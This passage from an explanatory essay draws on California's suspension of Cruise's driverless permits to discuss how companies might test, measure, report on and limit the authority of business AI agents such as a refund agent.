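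On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The department gave two main grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information (Times of San Diego). The suspension in effect returned Cruise to the first stage. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and the DMV told it what it would have to do to get the other permits back, according to GM Authority (2023).

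Before the crash, San Francisco had asked the CPUC to let driverless cars expand in increments, and only after meeting safety requirements. On the day of the suspension, the City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) repeated the city's objection to unlimited expansion. Smaller increments would have put fewer cars with the fault on the road, but they might not have revealed it any sooner, since fewer cars would have had fewer unusual crashes.

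The suspension came 22 days after the crash, and in that time the DMV had to rely partly on an account from the company it was judging. The DMV wrote in its order that the omission hindered a timely evaluation. A reporting rule is much less effective if the company can leave out the worst part, so a regulator also needs access to the recordings.

The case also bears on RAND's fear of a backlash. After one badly handled crash stopped a company's driverless service in California, Waymo expanded in the same state under the same regulators. A regulator that can demote one company may protect the others, because the public has less reason to demand a ban on all of them.

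### What software agents can copy

Driving is a fairly stable task. A left turn next month will be much like one today, so past miles remain useful evidence, at least until the software changes. The refund agent's work is almost as stable, because claims resemble each other and the returns policy seldom changes. But a general office agent may sort invoices on Monday and edit a contract on Tuesday, and sorting a thousand invoices correctly is little evidence that it will edit the contract well. Companies can get some of the same stability by authorizing narrow jobs separately, as the World Economic Forum proposes.

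Unlike most robotaxi passengers, the shop's customers also sometimes try to trick the agent out of money, and they adapt once they learn what works. Last month's fraud rate is therefore a less dependable guide to the future than last month's crash rate.

Driverless cars have an obvious measure of exposure, the mile, and decades of human crash records for comparison. Business agents have no common unit, and an error rate per tool call can be very different from one per job. The shop can use completed claims as its unit and compare its agent's error rate with its clerks' on similar claims. Comparing its agent with another shop's would require both shops to use the same unit and definition of an error.

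Mandatory reporting is harder for one company to copy. NHTSA requires reports of even minor crashes, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for each company. No register of business agents' failures is as complete, so an anonymous survey of 140 people is among the better sources on how often approved systems fail. Companies report some failures voluntarily, but those that report most honestly may look the least safe.

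The most valuable feature of driverless car permitting may be the outside authority. The DMV doesn't earn more when Waymo adds a city, and it can revoke a permit a company wants to keep. A business that expands its own agent's authority usually has no such check. Large companies can partly imitate this check by letting a risk owner lower an agent's limits without the consent of the department that benefits. Requiring a government permit for every refund agent would be excessive, but the case for a permit is stronger when an agent's mistakes would mainly harm people who never chose to use it, as a robotaxi's do.

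Driverless cars are a better guide to widening access than to widening authority. When Waymo adds a neighborhood, its cars do much the same thing for more people, and the stakes of a typical mile stay about the same. By contrast, raising the shop's limit from $20 to $500 changes the stakes of each decision. The closest equivalent for a car is removing its safety driver, which California treats as a separate stage with its own permit.
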